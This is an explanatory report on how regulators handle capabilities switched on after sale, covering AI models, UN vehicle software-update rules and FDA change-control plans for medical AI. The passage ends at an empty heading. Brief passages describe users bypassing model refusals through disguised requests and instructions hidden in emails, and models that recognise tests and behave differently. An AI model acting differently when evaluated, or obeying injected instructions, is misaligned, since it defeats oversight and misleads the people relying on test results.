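# Approving AI capabilities that are switched on after release

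## What it means for a capability to ship switched off

Makers of cars, medical devices and AI models can sell a product with a capability switched off and enable it later, often through a software update. Tesla did this in the Netherlands. Owners bought cars with the cameras and computer already fitted, but could not use the function that takes over much of the driving while the driver watches the road. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved version 2026.3.6 of the function's software (The Next Web, 2026). The first owners began to receive it a day later (TeslaMagz, *Tesla begins first European FSD rollout in the Netherlands after RDW approval*, 2026). Tesla had needed a separate, earlier approval to sell the cars, which covered them without the function.

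An approval certificate records an authority's finding, on a given date, that a product meets given rules. *Activation*, making a dormant capability usable after release, may come months or years later. How far the finding at sale can be relied on after activation depends largely on why the capability was dormant, and there are three different reasons it might be.

### Gated, added and undetected capabilities

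A *gated capability* is one that the developer knows the product has but keeps off, for some or all users, with a switch or filter the developer controls. For example, some cars are sold with heating wires already in the seats, but software keeps the heat off until the owner pays for it. Similarly, an AI company may have a model that can give expert help with laboratory work on viruses, and use a filter to block such answers for the public but not for researchers whose identity it has checked. Anthropic has released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards for different users.

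A product may also lack a capability at release and gain it later, as a phone does when its owner installs an app that translates street signs. This is an *added capability*, a kind that language models acquire easily. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper on the most capable models, compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with her tools. A model with a calculator, a search engine and a few examples does much better than it does unaided, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Further training on specialised data can also improve its performance, as can more computing time per answer or a better-worded request.

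An *undetected capability* is already in the product at release, but no earlier test revealed it. The best-known AI example is more a fault than a skill. Years after OpenAI first released GPT-3, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. Users can discover useful and dangerous abilities in the same way. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do.

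| Capability | Who knows of it at release | Who can switch it on | Can a test before release reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | The developer | The developer, or a user who gets round the filter | Yes, if the testers have the switch on |
| Added | Nobody for certain, though the developer may have plans | Anyone able to retrain, equip or prompt the product in a new way | Partly, by trying the additions already known |
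| Undetected | Nobody | Whoever first hits on the right input | Perhaps, but finding nothing proves little |

Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. The Tesla function is somewhere between gated and added, because the hardware was already in the car but the software that controls it came with the download. The discovery that a language model solves more problems when asked to reason step by step is harder to classify. The model did not change, so there is a fair argument that the capability was there all along and went undetected. But it seems more useful to count new prompting methods as additions, like tools, because testers cannot try a method that nobody has invented. The label "undetected" then fits best when testers could have found the capability with the methods available at the time.

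Testing can show that a model has a capability more easily than it can rule one out. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an explainer from a European think tank, uses lying as an example. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know that it can lie. If it lies in none, they have learned about a hundred situations and can only guess about the rest. They also don't know how many capabilities there are to find. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the announcement of an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A clean result from such a model may be partly due to its recognising the test.

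### How a language model is built and served

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make language models. A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called *weights*, and training adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second stage, post-training, takes less computing and more human labour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones, until it meets their specifications.

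The comparison with the heated seat is misleading in one respect. A car maker knows which wire feeds the seat, but engineers do not write a language model's abilities by hand. The model is a vast file of numbers, with no labelled part for chemistry that the developer could remove. The developer therefore mostly keeps a capability off by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by placing a control between the model and the user.

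People usually use an AI model as part of a larger system. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Such a system typically has a *system prompt*, text that the developer places before each conversation to set how the model should behave. It may also have tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and *scaffolding*, software that lets the model make plans and act on them. Often it has a *safety classifier*, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and stops the main model from responding to some requests.

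The last step is delivering the model to users. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model.

Someone can turn a capability on at almost every point in this chain. The quickest way is to loosen the classifier or exempt certain users from it, which immediately releases whatever the model could already do. Editing the system prompt is about as fast. Neither change installs anything on the user's machine, so the user may not notice it. Connecting a new tool takes more work. The developer can also let the model spend longer on each answer by writing out intermediate steps, which alone lets it solve harder problems. The most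 fundamental change is to the weights, through further training, and some companies sell this as a service in which the customer decides what the model will learn. Users can also find a better prompt without anyone's permission.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer initial training. A growing share of progress therefore comes from stages that developers can still change after release. If an authority bases a certificate on an examination at launch, it will have examined the part of the product that changes least.

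"Off" also means something weaker for an AI capability than for a car seat. Anderljung and colleagues describe how users have repeatedly got round trained refusals by disguising a request or hiding instructions in an email that the model reads. Developers respond by layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, the others still apply. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. A gated AI capability is perhaps best thought of as off for people who do not try very hard to use it, with the developer working to raise the effort required.

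A developer that lets people download a model's weights can no longer control whether a capability stays switched off. The classifier and system prompt stay on the developer's servers, and anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model, LLaMA, and gave its weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. In March a group at Stanford University trained the model further for less than $600 to try to recreate ChatGPT. Later research found that this method did not match the capabilities of the larger model it imitated, so the episode is weak evidence about how much an outsider can add, but better evidence that Meta had lost control of the model.

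### Three ways to regulate a product

Regulators have three basic ways to regulate product safety: approve the product before sale, let the maker certify it and order a recall if it proves defective, or approve the maker's procedures. Most regimes combine them.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes approval regulation as a framework of licences and certificates that legally clears a product for development, production and marketing. The US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate to approve the design of an aircraft and its parts, and a production certificate to approve the manufacture of copies of that design. In the European Union, a car model needs *type approval*, an authority's certificate that it meets the rules, before it can be sold. One such authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for whole vehicles and components.

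Such a certificate attests that someone other than the maker examined a specified version and found that it met specified requirements. It is valuable, and it can cover a gated capability if the maker discloses the capability and the authority tests with it switched on. The authority has nothing to test yet for an added capability. For an undetected one, it can honestly report only which tests it ran and that it found nothing. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew this conclusion about its own work and, as CFG recounts, declined to designate any AI system as "safe".

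The EU's guide to its product rules treats a substantially modified product as a new one, which may need a fresh assessment. The law firm Cooley (2022) sets out the guide's three-point test, and the first point is whether the product's original performance, purpose or type has changed without this being foreseen in the initial assessment. It therefore matters whether the maker described the later function in that assessment, which raises the question of how detailed the description has to be. Approval can also be ongoing. Anderljung and colleagues sketch a licence to deploy a frontier model that the developer would keep only while it could show compliance with safety standards, though they would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities.

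The United States takes the opposite approach to cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards but does not approve vehicles. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the law requires manufacturers to certify their own products and to use "reasonable care" in doing so, with civil penalties of up to $27,168 per violation. NHTSA can then require a recall of vehicles that break a standard or have a safety-related defect. In a 2020 notice, NHTSA held that the official test procedures govern its own compliance checks and that manufacturers need not design vehicles so that testers can carry them out, so certification does not imply that the official tests can be run on a car.

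For dormant capabilities, recall matters more than certification. A manufacturer need not certify equipment that no federal standard covers, but if the equipment proves to have a safety-related defect, the manufacturer must still notify owners and provide a remedy. In principle, that duty covers even a function nobody had thought of at the time of sale. Its weakness is that the defect has to appear first, possibly in a crash. Recall would work tolerably for an AI model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, but it would fail for downloaded weights, because nobody can retrieve every copy.

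The remaining instrument is to regulate how the maker works. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for using this approach, called management-based regulation, on AI. The firm must write a plan to identify and monitor risks, put protective procedures in place, document its changes and keep the plan up to date, and outsiders may audit all of this. They argue that AI products are too varied, and change too fast, for a regulator to fix the right design or test in advance. They allow an exception for narrow functions such as AI-assisted braking, which could reasonably face the same performance test as any other brakes. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025) extends the argument to models with many uses, and expresses doubt that performance standards or liability after the fact would do much better than fixed rules, because both are hard to monitor and enforce.

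The evidence for this approach comes from other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after a similar requirement for food producers. They add that good results are never guaranteed. Regulators in those fields could count emissions and illnesses, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose model. Their AI example is a conjecture about a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night in 2018. They suggest that a compulsory outside review of the company's plan might have prompted more testing after dark.

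Approval regimes already include some process regulation. The European Commission considers it necessary both to prove conformity before a product reaches the market (conformity assessment) and to check products afterwards (market surveillance). Between these two stages, the European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires manufacturers to have procedures that keep series production in conformity and to take adequate account of design changes.

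Of the three instruments, only approval of procedures can provide any assurance, on the day of sale, about how a maker will handle a capability that does not exist yet. It shows that the maker has a competent way of deciding whether to release a change. But the maker may follow the procedure faithfully and still release something harmful, and an auditor who checks the paperwork may never see the product run. The approval also binds only the firm that holds it, so a stranger who downloads the weights and trains the model further has no approved procedures to follow.

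## Vehicle rules for updates that enable new functions

The main rule on functions that carmakers add or enable after sale is UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 22 January 2021. It is part of a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it covers cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. The regulation adds approval of a maker's procedures to the older approval of the vehicle (UN, 2021).

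In the European Union, the regulation has applied since July 2024 to all new approvals of mass-produced vehicle types, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from Britain's vehicle approval agency, the VCA. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles of older types, if the maker updates them after registration in ways that affect approved characteristics.

### From the maker's certificate to the single update

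A maker first applies for a certificate for its *software update management system*, its procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates. It submits documents describing the system and signs a declaration that the procedures exist and that it will maintain them. The authority, or a test organisation it appoints (a *technical service*), then assesses the maker. VCA describes this as an audit with interviews, very different from its work under conventional vehicle rules. The certificate lasts at most three years. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the Dutch authority keeps checking during that time, with information and cooperation from the maker, and can change or withdraw the certificate early.

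Once it has the certificate, the maker applies for approval of a vehicle type and provides a representative vehicle. The authority or technical service then tests a sample of the maker's documented measures, which concern how updates reach the car. For example, the maker must protect updates against tampering, and the car must have enough power to complete an update and be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if the update fails. A car can pass these tests without anyone having examined what a future update will do. The steering, brakes and other systems need approval under separate regulations.

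After that, the maker assesses and records each update under its certified procedures. If it concludes that the update does not affect any approval, it can release the update without showing it to anyone.

### Which updates the rule covers

The regulation defines a software update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", and adds that this includes a change of configuration parameters. The natural reading is that a maker has sent an update even if the package only changes a feature flag, a setting that turns installed code on or off.

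A maker might still argue that a change of setting with no new version of the software is not an update. The Spanish translation in the EU's Official Journal, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), slightly supports this argument. It refers to a new version that *involves* a change of parameters, which makes the change part of an update and not a kind of update. The argument would probably fail, because the translation has no legal force and the argument would defeat much of the regulation's purpose. But the regulation would have dealt with dormant functions better if it had explicitly covered a change of setting alone.

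"Execution" is also defined broadly, as "installing and activating an update that has been downloaded". Before execution, the maker must be able to tell the owner what the update is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions. The maker therefore still has duties after the download. However, this definition refers to activating an update, and a function can remain switched off inside an update that is already running.

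The provisions that deal with functions as such are among the procedures that an authority must verify before it issues the certificate. Under paragraphs 7.1.1.8 to 7.1.1.12, a maker needs procedures for the following:

- **7.1.1.8:** assessing and recording whether an update will affect any type-approved system, including the parameters that define the system or that the authority used to approve it.
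- **7.1.1.9:** assessing and recording whether an update will "add, alter or enable any functions that were not present, or enabled" at type approval, or will alter or disable other parameters or functions defined in legislation.
- **7.1.1.10:** assessing and recording whether an update will affect any other system needed for safe and continued operation, or will add or alter functionality compared with when the vehicle was registered.
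- **7.1.1.11:** informing the vehicle's user about updates.
- **7.1.1.12:** giving authorities the software register and the list of vehicles that an update is meant for, for purposes such as market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspection.

Enabling a dormant function therefore falls under paragraph 7.1.1.9. Paragraph 7.1.1.10 uses only the words "add or alter", and compares the car with its state at registration instead of at type approval. The Spanish text has the same numbering and also uses the verb *habilitará* ("will enable") in 7.1.1.9.

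Paragraph 7.1.1.9 requires a maker to consider whether entries in the approval file will need changing, whether the test results no longer cover the modified vehicle, and whether the change will affect the type approval. It does not forbid the maker to enable any function, and it does not by itself require the maker to tell the authority. The point about test results matters most for dormant functions. If the authority tested the car with the function switched on, and the maker then sold it with the function off, the old results may still cover the car when the maker enables the function. If the tests covered only the car without the function, the results almost certainly won't cover the car once the function is enabled.

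It is unclear which functions the paragraph covers. "Any functions" would include heated seats, which have little to do with road safety. But the second half of the sentence refers to "other" functions defined in legislation, and a maker could take that word to mean that the first half also covers only regulated functions. The broad reading seems better to me for safety design, because a maker cannot know that a function is irrelevant to the approval without assessing it.

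### Who decides that an approval must change

The maker first judges whether a modification must be reported. Under paragraph 8.1, it must notify the authority of every modification of the vehicle type that affects technical performance or the documents the regulation requires. The regulations on steering and other systems have similar clauses for their own approvals.

After the maker notifies the authority of a modification, the authority may accept that the modified vehicle still complies with the earlier approval, or it may require a further test report from the technical service. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval. An *extension* widens the existing approval to cover the modified vehicle. The authority gives each extension a serial number and informs the other countries applying the regulation.

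The maker has to keep a record of every update, including those it never reports. According to slides from the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021), the record must include the update's purpose, the functions it may affect, its effect on approved systems, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it has passed verification and validation. The regulation also requires the maker to note whether it sought approval for the update. An auditor can use this note to find the updates for which the maker decided it needed no approval.

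### What the software identifier proves

The regulation provides for an identifier, the *RXSWIN* ("RX Software Identification Number"), because a car's software version number does not indicate which approvals the software affects. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation. For example, R79SWIN identifies the software relevant to approval under Regulation No. 79, on steering. A car can have several RXSWINs, and one software component may be relevant to more than one of them.

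The maker defines each RXSWIN and keeps a register of the relevant software versions before and after an update, with checksums or similar data that reveal whether anyone has altered the files. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port. If the car does not store it, the maker must declare to the authority which software versions belong to which approvals, and the inspector reads the versions instead.

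Together, the identifier and the register can show that a car has the software its maker has linked to a given approval. They cannot show that the software is safe or that the maker classified an update correctly. The maker has to change the identifier only when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. If the maker wrongly decides that an update is irrelevant to the approval, the identifier stays the same and the car still appears to match its approval.

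It is also hard to tell which cars have changed. The maker must list the vehicles an update is meant for, but owners may postpone it or never install it. *Topic Group XXII on Dynamic Vehicle Characteristics*, from EReg, the association of European vehicle registration authorities, found no clear obligation on makers to register which cars had received which software. The group was still considering whether registration authorities should hold this data.

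### A lane-change function enabled after sale

Suppose a maker sells a car with the cameras, radar, steering motor and code for changing lanes on a motorway, but leaves the function off. The maker has a steering approval under Regulation No. 79 but has not submitted the lane-change function for approval. Two years later, it wants to enable the function by sending out an update that changes one setting.

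The maker's engineers would start with paragraph 7.1.1.8 and find that the update affects steering, an approved system. Under 7.1.1.9 they would record that the update enables a function that was not enabled at type approval, that the approval file doesn't describe the function, and that nobody has tested the car changing lanes by itself. They would also have to trace how the function depends on other systems, such as the brakes and indicators. They would then check the last known configuration of each car due to receive the update, because a car with an older radar unit might have the code but not the hardware to use it safely.

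The size of the software change does not matter here, because changing a single setting can make the old tests useless.

The maker would then go to the authority. Regulation No. 171 governs systems that help with driving while the driver stays in control. The UN introduced it partly to allow functions that exceed the limits in Regulation No. 79. If the lane-change function exceeds those limits, the maker needs an approval under Regulation No. 171, and the technical service has to examine the car with the function switched on. The steering approval may also need an extension.

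| Item | At sale | After the function is on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval under Regulation No. 171 | None | New approval, based on tests with the function on |
| Steering approval under Regulation No. 79 | Covers the car with the function off | Confirmed or extended, as the authority decides |
| Approval file | No description of the function | Describes the function and the hardware and software it uses |
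| R171SWIN | None | Assigned, if the vehicle type uses the identifier |
| R79SWIN | Original number | New number if the steering approval changes |
| Software register | Original versions and checksums | Entries for before and after the update |
| Certificate for the update management system | Valid for up to three years | Unchanged, unless the maker changes its procedures |

Once the approvals are in place, the maker can release the package. Before the update, the owner must be able to find out what will change and how long it will take. If installing it while driving could be unsafe, the maker must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. Afterwards, the owner must be able to find out whether the update succeeded and what has changed in the manual.

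A maker could get most of this done before the first sale by having the authority test the lane-change function and then selling the car with it switched off. The update that switches it on would still need an assessment and a record, but perhaps no new tests. This only works if the software has not changed in the meantime. Two years of other updates to the cameras and steering could undermine the original results, just as a new function would.

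### Changes under discussion in 2026

The original regulation leaves the identifier optional. In November 2025 the World Forum, the UN body that adopts vehicle regulations, voted 42 to none for a revised version, the 01 series of amendments, which rewrites the provisions on the identifier. Type approval developed around the moment a vehicle goes on the market, but Regulation No. 156 also needs administrative rules for showing that a vehicle complies at later dates. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that collects the working papers, lists a plan from the same month to address this, which includes a numbering system for extensions that result from software updates.

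For the identifier to work, the regulations on individual systems must also provide for it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a plan to write it into 13 regulations, including those on steering and driver assistance. One part of the plan is directly relevant to dormant functions. When a maker stops producing a model, it normally reports that production has definitively ended. Under the proposal, production would not count as definitively ended if the maker still intends to obtain extensions for updates to cars already on the road. Makers could also apply for new approvals that distinguish software in registered cars from software in new ones.

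The proposal was still unsettled in September 2026, when the working party responsible for automated vehicles asked for a revised version before its next session. The Netherlands had raised concerns that month about discontinued vehicles and multiple approvals, according to the minutes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Carmakers' and suppliers' associations wanted to remove from the driver-assistance regulation a requirement to comply with the 01 series. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records that, earlier in the year, the carmakers' association OICA had doubted that identifier provisions in every regulation would add much and had warned of circular references.

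Japan's questions to the group are more practical and show how much is still unclear. Can a maker assign an identifier when it extends an approval from the old version of the regulation to the new one? Will authorities other than the one that granted the approval have access to the maker's register? Can a maker carry out an update that affects an approval if the regulation behind that approval does not yet mention the identifier? Access for other authorities matters a great deal in a treaty system because a car approved in one country may be driven only in another.

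For cars that do not store the identifier, Japan also proposed in September to drop the duty to declare software versions each time they change. Its 20 November draft keeps that duty and adds a requirement to provide a link between the versions on the car and the identifier. This would be more useful to inspectors, because without the link they have a list of versions and no easy way to connect them to an approval.

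The group's draft terms of reference, which run to November 2029, mention a possible classification of updates. Common classes would give makers less discretion to treat enabling a function as a minor change.

### Makers that classify their own updates

One criticism of Regulation No. 156 is that a maker decides whether its own update needs outside scrutiny. Notifying the authority may lead to new tests and a delay, so the maker has a reason to find that an update changes nothing important. It may also make an honest mistake, especially when a new function depends on systems built by different teams or suppliers.

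Paragraph 9.1.3 requires the authority to review the maker's processes and decisions periodically, "particularly for instances where the vehicle manufacturer chose not to notify" it of an update. The authority can verify the update management system at any time and withdraw its certificate. It can also withdraw the vehicle's type approval if the maker breaks the rules. The maker has to record its reasoning about approved systems for every update, so an auditor can check that reasoning.

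I think this works reasonably well against deliberate evasion but less well against honest error. A maker that repeatedly hides new functions leaves evidence and risks losing approvals it needs to sell cars. But the authority may review a sample, for which the regulation sets no minimum size, and production checks are normally three years apart. By the time an auditor finds a misjudged update, thousands of people may have been driving with it for months. The three-year limit on a maker's certificate also puts less pressure on the maker than it seems to, because the certificate's expiry does not end existing type approvals.

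The audit also depends on which authority has the power to act. Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle. It proposed that the same authority do both. Industry associations objected that makers would need several approvals for one management system, and the September 2026 meeting ended without consensus. For dormant functions, Germany's argument is stronger, because the authority that has to judge whether old tests still cover a car ought to know how the maker reaches such judgements.

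### China and the United States

China relies more on advance reporting. In February 2025, its industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice on cars with driver assistance or over-the-air updates. The notice requires makers to file updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update changes technical parameters in the product's approval, the maker must first have the approval amended. A 2021 ministry policy had already barred makers from adding or updating automated driving functions over the air without approval.

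The Chinese ministry would therefore hear of the lane-change update even if the maker thought it irrelevant to the approval. In Europe, authorities try to catch such unreported updates through audits. But filing an update with the ministry does not mean that anyone tests it, and officials who receive every update may read few of them closely.

In the United States, the maker's own certification covers a vehicle only until its first sale to a user. Federal law also forbids a maker from knowingly disabling equipment it installed to meet a safety standard, so an update may not, for example, switch off a required warning light. If no federal standard covers automatic lane changes, the maker can enable them in an overnight update, but it must recall the cars if the function proves defective.

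Neither country belongs to the 1958 treaty, but both are parties to a separate 1998 agreement under which governments can write global technical regulations without requiring approval before sale. The UN's expert group did not plan such a regulation for software updates and issued recommendations instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's British co-chair explained in 2021 that acceptance criteria, the results a change must reach before release, were difficult to define because they would depend on how each vehicle was equipped.

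## Medical device rules that approve a plan of future changes

Under American medical device law, each maker writes the acceptance criteria for its own product, which avoids the difficulty the UN's vehicle group had with common criteria. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later release the listed changes without seeking authorisation again.

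### Software that changes faster than clearances

An AI device reaches the American market by one of three routes. Most makers use a 510(k) submission, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the *predicate*. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. Each route ends in a decision about the version FDA reviewed.

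A maker normally has to return to FDA before it changes what the device is for, or makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. AI makers want to make such changes often. They retrain a model on more scans to improve how well it finds tumours, and that improvement can require a new submission. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median wait of 151 days for AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. At that pace, a maker that submitted a retrained model twice a year would spend about ten months of the year waiting.

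Leaving the software unchanged also has drawbacks. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of European rules, describes how changes in patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment gradually make a fixed model less accurate. Makers often sell fixed models despite this, to avoid the paperwork and cost of a new assessment. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, regulatory bottlenecks could also keep improvements in surgical software from reaching patients.

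Most authorised medical AI devices use fixed algorithms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), so they change when the maker replaces the model. Some of the literature gives the impression that they learn continuously while in use. For example, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a paper on principles for such plans, describes models as evolving when exposed to new data. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but encourages makers to limit what the software may change.

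### The law and the guidance

In a discussion paper in April 2019, FDA proposed approving plans for future changes to a device. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a maker does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change consistent with an authorised plan. FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

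The statute covers many kinds of device. FDA gives the details for AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it finalized on 4 December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version differed little from the 2023 draft, except that its title now covered AI in general instead of only machine learning.

The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), reissued in August. According to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a consultancy newsletter, FDA removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The 2024 text had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, and it had endorsed the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The substance seems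 unchanged. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three-part plan, limits and six worked examples in the August version.

The guidance is not binding, so a maker may take another approach that satisfies the law. An authorised plan has more force because it becomes part of the authorised device. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which means nobody may lawfully sell it across state lines. FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

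### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. FDA wants only a limited number, each specific enough to test. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the changes, and whether every device will receive the same version. For example, a hospital with unusual patients might get its own version, but the maker would have to describe in advance the conditions that justify one.

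FDA regards three types of change as potentially suitable for a plan of future changes. The first is improving measured performance by retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is extending the inputs, for instance by accepting images from another scanner or adding the patient's age. The third is making certain changes to use and performance, such as authorising the device for a subgroup of the original patient population once there is enough data on that subgroup.

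The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** The maker explains how it will collect new data and keep test cases away from the people developing the model. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The maker also has to fix the *reference standard*, the method for deciding the right answer in each case, such as a panel of radiologists.
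- **Retraining:** The protocol identifies which parts of the model may change, what will trigger retraining, and how the maker will limit overfitting, in which a model learns its training cases too closely and does worse on new ones.
- **Performance evaluation:** The maker fixes the study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It must also check that the change has not damaged something it was meant to leave alone.
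- **Update procedures:** These cover how the new version will reach devices, how users will learn of it, how the label will change, and how the maker will monitor the device afterwards.

A table links every planned change to the methods that apply to it, which stops a maker from listing a change without supplying tests for it.

In the *impact assessment*, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients. The maker compares the original device with versions that each include only one change, then considers all the changes together, because they can interact. For example, adding support for a new X-ray machine and retraining on images from the old machines might each pass testing, but the retrained model could then do worse on images from the new machine.

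### Retraining a patient monitor

One hypothetical example in the guidance is software for intensive care units that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms. To release the new version, the maker must show a significant reduction in false alarms without too large a loss of *sensitivity*, the share of real episodes that the software catches.

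FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original software catches 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. This allowance is called a *non-inferiority margin*. If the retrained software catches 89.5% in testing, with a statistical range of 88.4% to 90.6%, it passes because the whole range is above 88%. With fewer test patients, the range might be 86% to 93%, and the same 89.5% would fail because the maker could not rule out a loss of more than two points.

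If the new version passes both tests, the maker doesn't need to make a new submission. It updates the label, tells users and records the change in its quality system, the procedures that govern its design and production.

A maker that compares each update only with the previous version can miss a gradual decline. Suppose five updates each lower sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points. Each drop would be within the margin, but together they would lower sensitivity from 90% to 82.5%. In the monitor example, the maker compares each update with the original device, so the second update would fail. FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version.

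In the variation that falls outside the plan, the maker retrains the model and finds that sensitivity and false alarms haven't changed, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add this to the device's stated uses, which requires a new submission because the plan doesn't mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

This example shows how a capability can appear as a by-product of an approved process. The maker followed its protocol for collecting data and retraining, and got an ability it had not planned. The plan still limits what the maker may claim, but only because the maker noticed the new ability and wanted to advertise it.

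### When a change fails its test

FDA recommends stating in the protocol that if a change fails an acceptance criterion and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not release the change. The maker would probably need a new submission to release it anyway. FDA also expects changes to a plan to need a new submission, so the maker could not avoid one by loosening the criterion.

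As an exception, the maker may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if, for example, a corrupted file spoiled the results. But the maker conducts the investigation itself, and repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, a model exactly at the edge of the margin would wrongly pass about once in 20 attempts, and its chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts would be about 23%. FDA asks makers how they will avoid learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly, but it does not limit the number of attempts.

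The rule is strict about methods as well as results. In another of FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but cannot use the reference standard in its protocol and substitutes another. The maker therefore needs a new submission.

### Intended use and functions shipped switched off

Section 515C requires every change in a plan to stay within the device's *intended use*, meaning its general purpose. FDA adds that changes should generally stay within the *indications for use*, which specify the condition and the patients the device is for. FDA believes most changes to either would be difficult to assess in advance, but it may accept some changes to the indications, such as use with an additional device.

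The guidance's example of feeding-tube software shows how this would affect a dormant function. The software reads chest X-rays and moves images that probably show a misplaced tube up the radiologist's queue. Its plan covers better detection of misplaced tubes and support for more X-ray machines. The maker then uses the same images to train the model to find pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), which the plan doesn't cover. The new function needs a new submission even though it proves as accurate as the old one.

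FDA's stated reason is that the plan did not include the pneumothorax function. Including it probably wouldn't have helped, because detecting a different condition would change at least the device's indications for use.

Suppose the maker had installed the pneumothorax function before sale and left it off. Changing one setting would enable it, but the maker would still be giving the device a use that FDA had not authorised. It matters little to FDA where the code is, because FDA looks at whether the device does something new for patients. The European vehicle rule similarly depends on whether an update enables a function that was off at approval.

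A plan could cover some dormant functions. The maker could include support for a second X-ray machine and enable it once tests showed equivalent performance. It could also hold back a feature for a subgroup of the original patient population until it had enough data and had achieved the result specified in the plan. In both cases, the device would still do the job that FDA reviewed.

For a function with a new purpose, the maker would do better to use the route open to the carmaker with the lane-change function, where the authority reviews the product with the function on and the maker then sells it with the function off. The maker needs a finished function and enough evidence to support it. A maker with only an idea for a function cannot use a plan to reserve permission for it.

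FDA recommends that the label mention that a plan exists but leave out changes that are not in the available version, because users might think they already had them. Planned changes belong in the public summary of FDA's decision. A hospital that wanted to know what its software might do next year would therefore have to look up that summary, which might not contain enough detail.

A deeper limitation is that intended use restricts the purposes for which a maker may offer a device, which can be narrower than what the device can do. If the maker of the patient monitor had noticed the predictive ability and said nothing, a nurse might still have learned to treat some alarms as early warnings. The restriction is also hard to enforce. Almarie and colleagues cite a review which found that nearly a fifth of AI devices marketed in the United States were advertised as having capabilities missing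 from their cleared indications.

### How many devices have a plan

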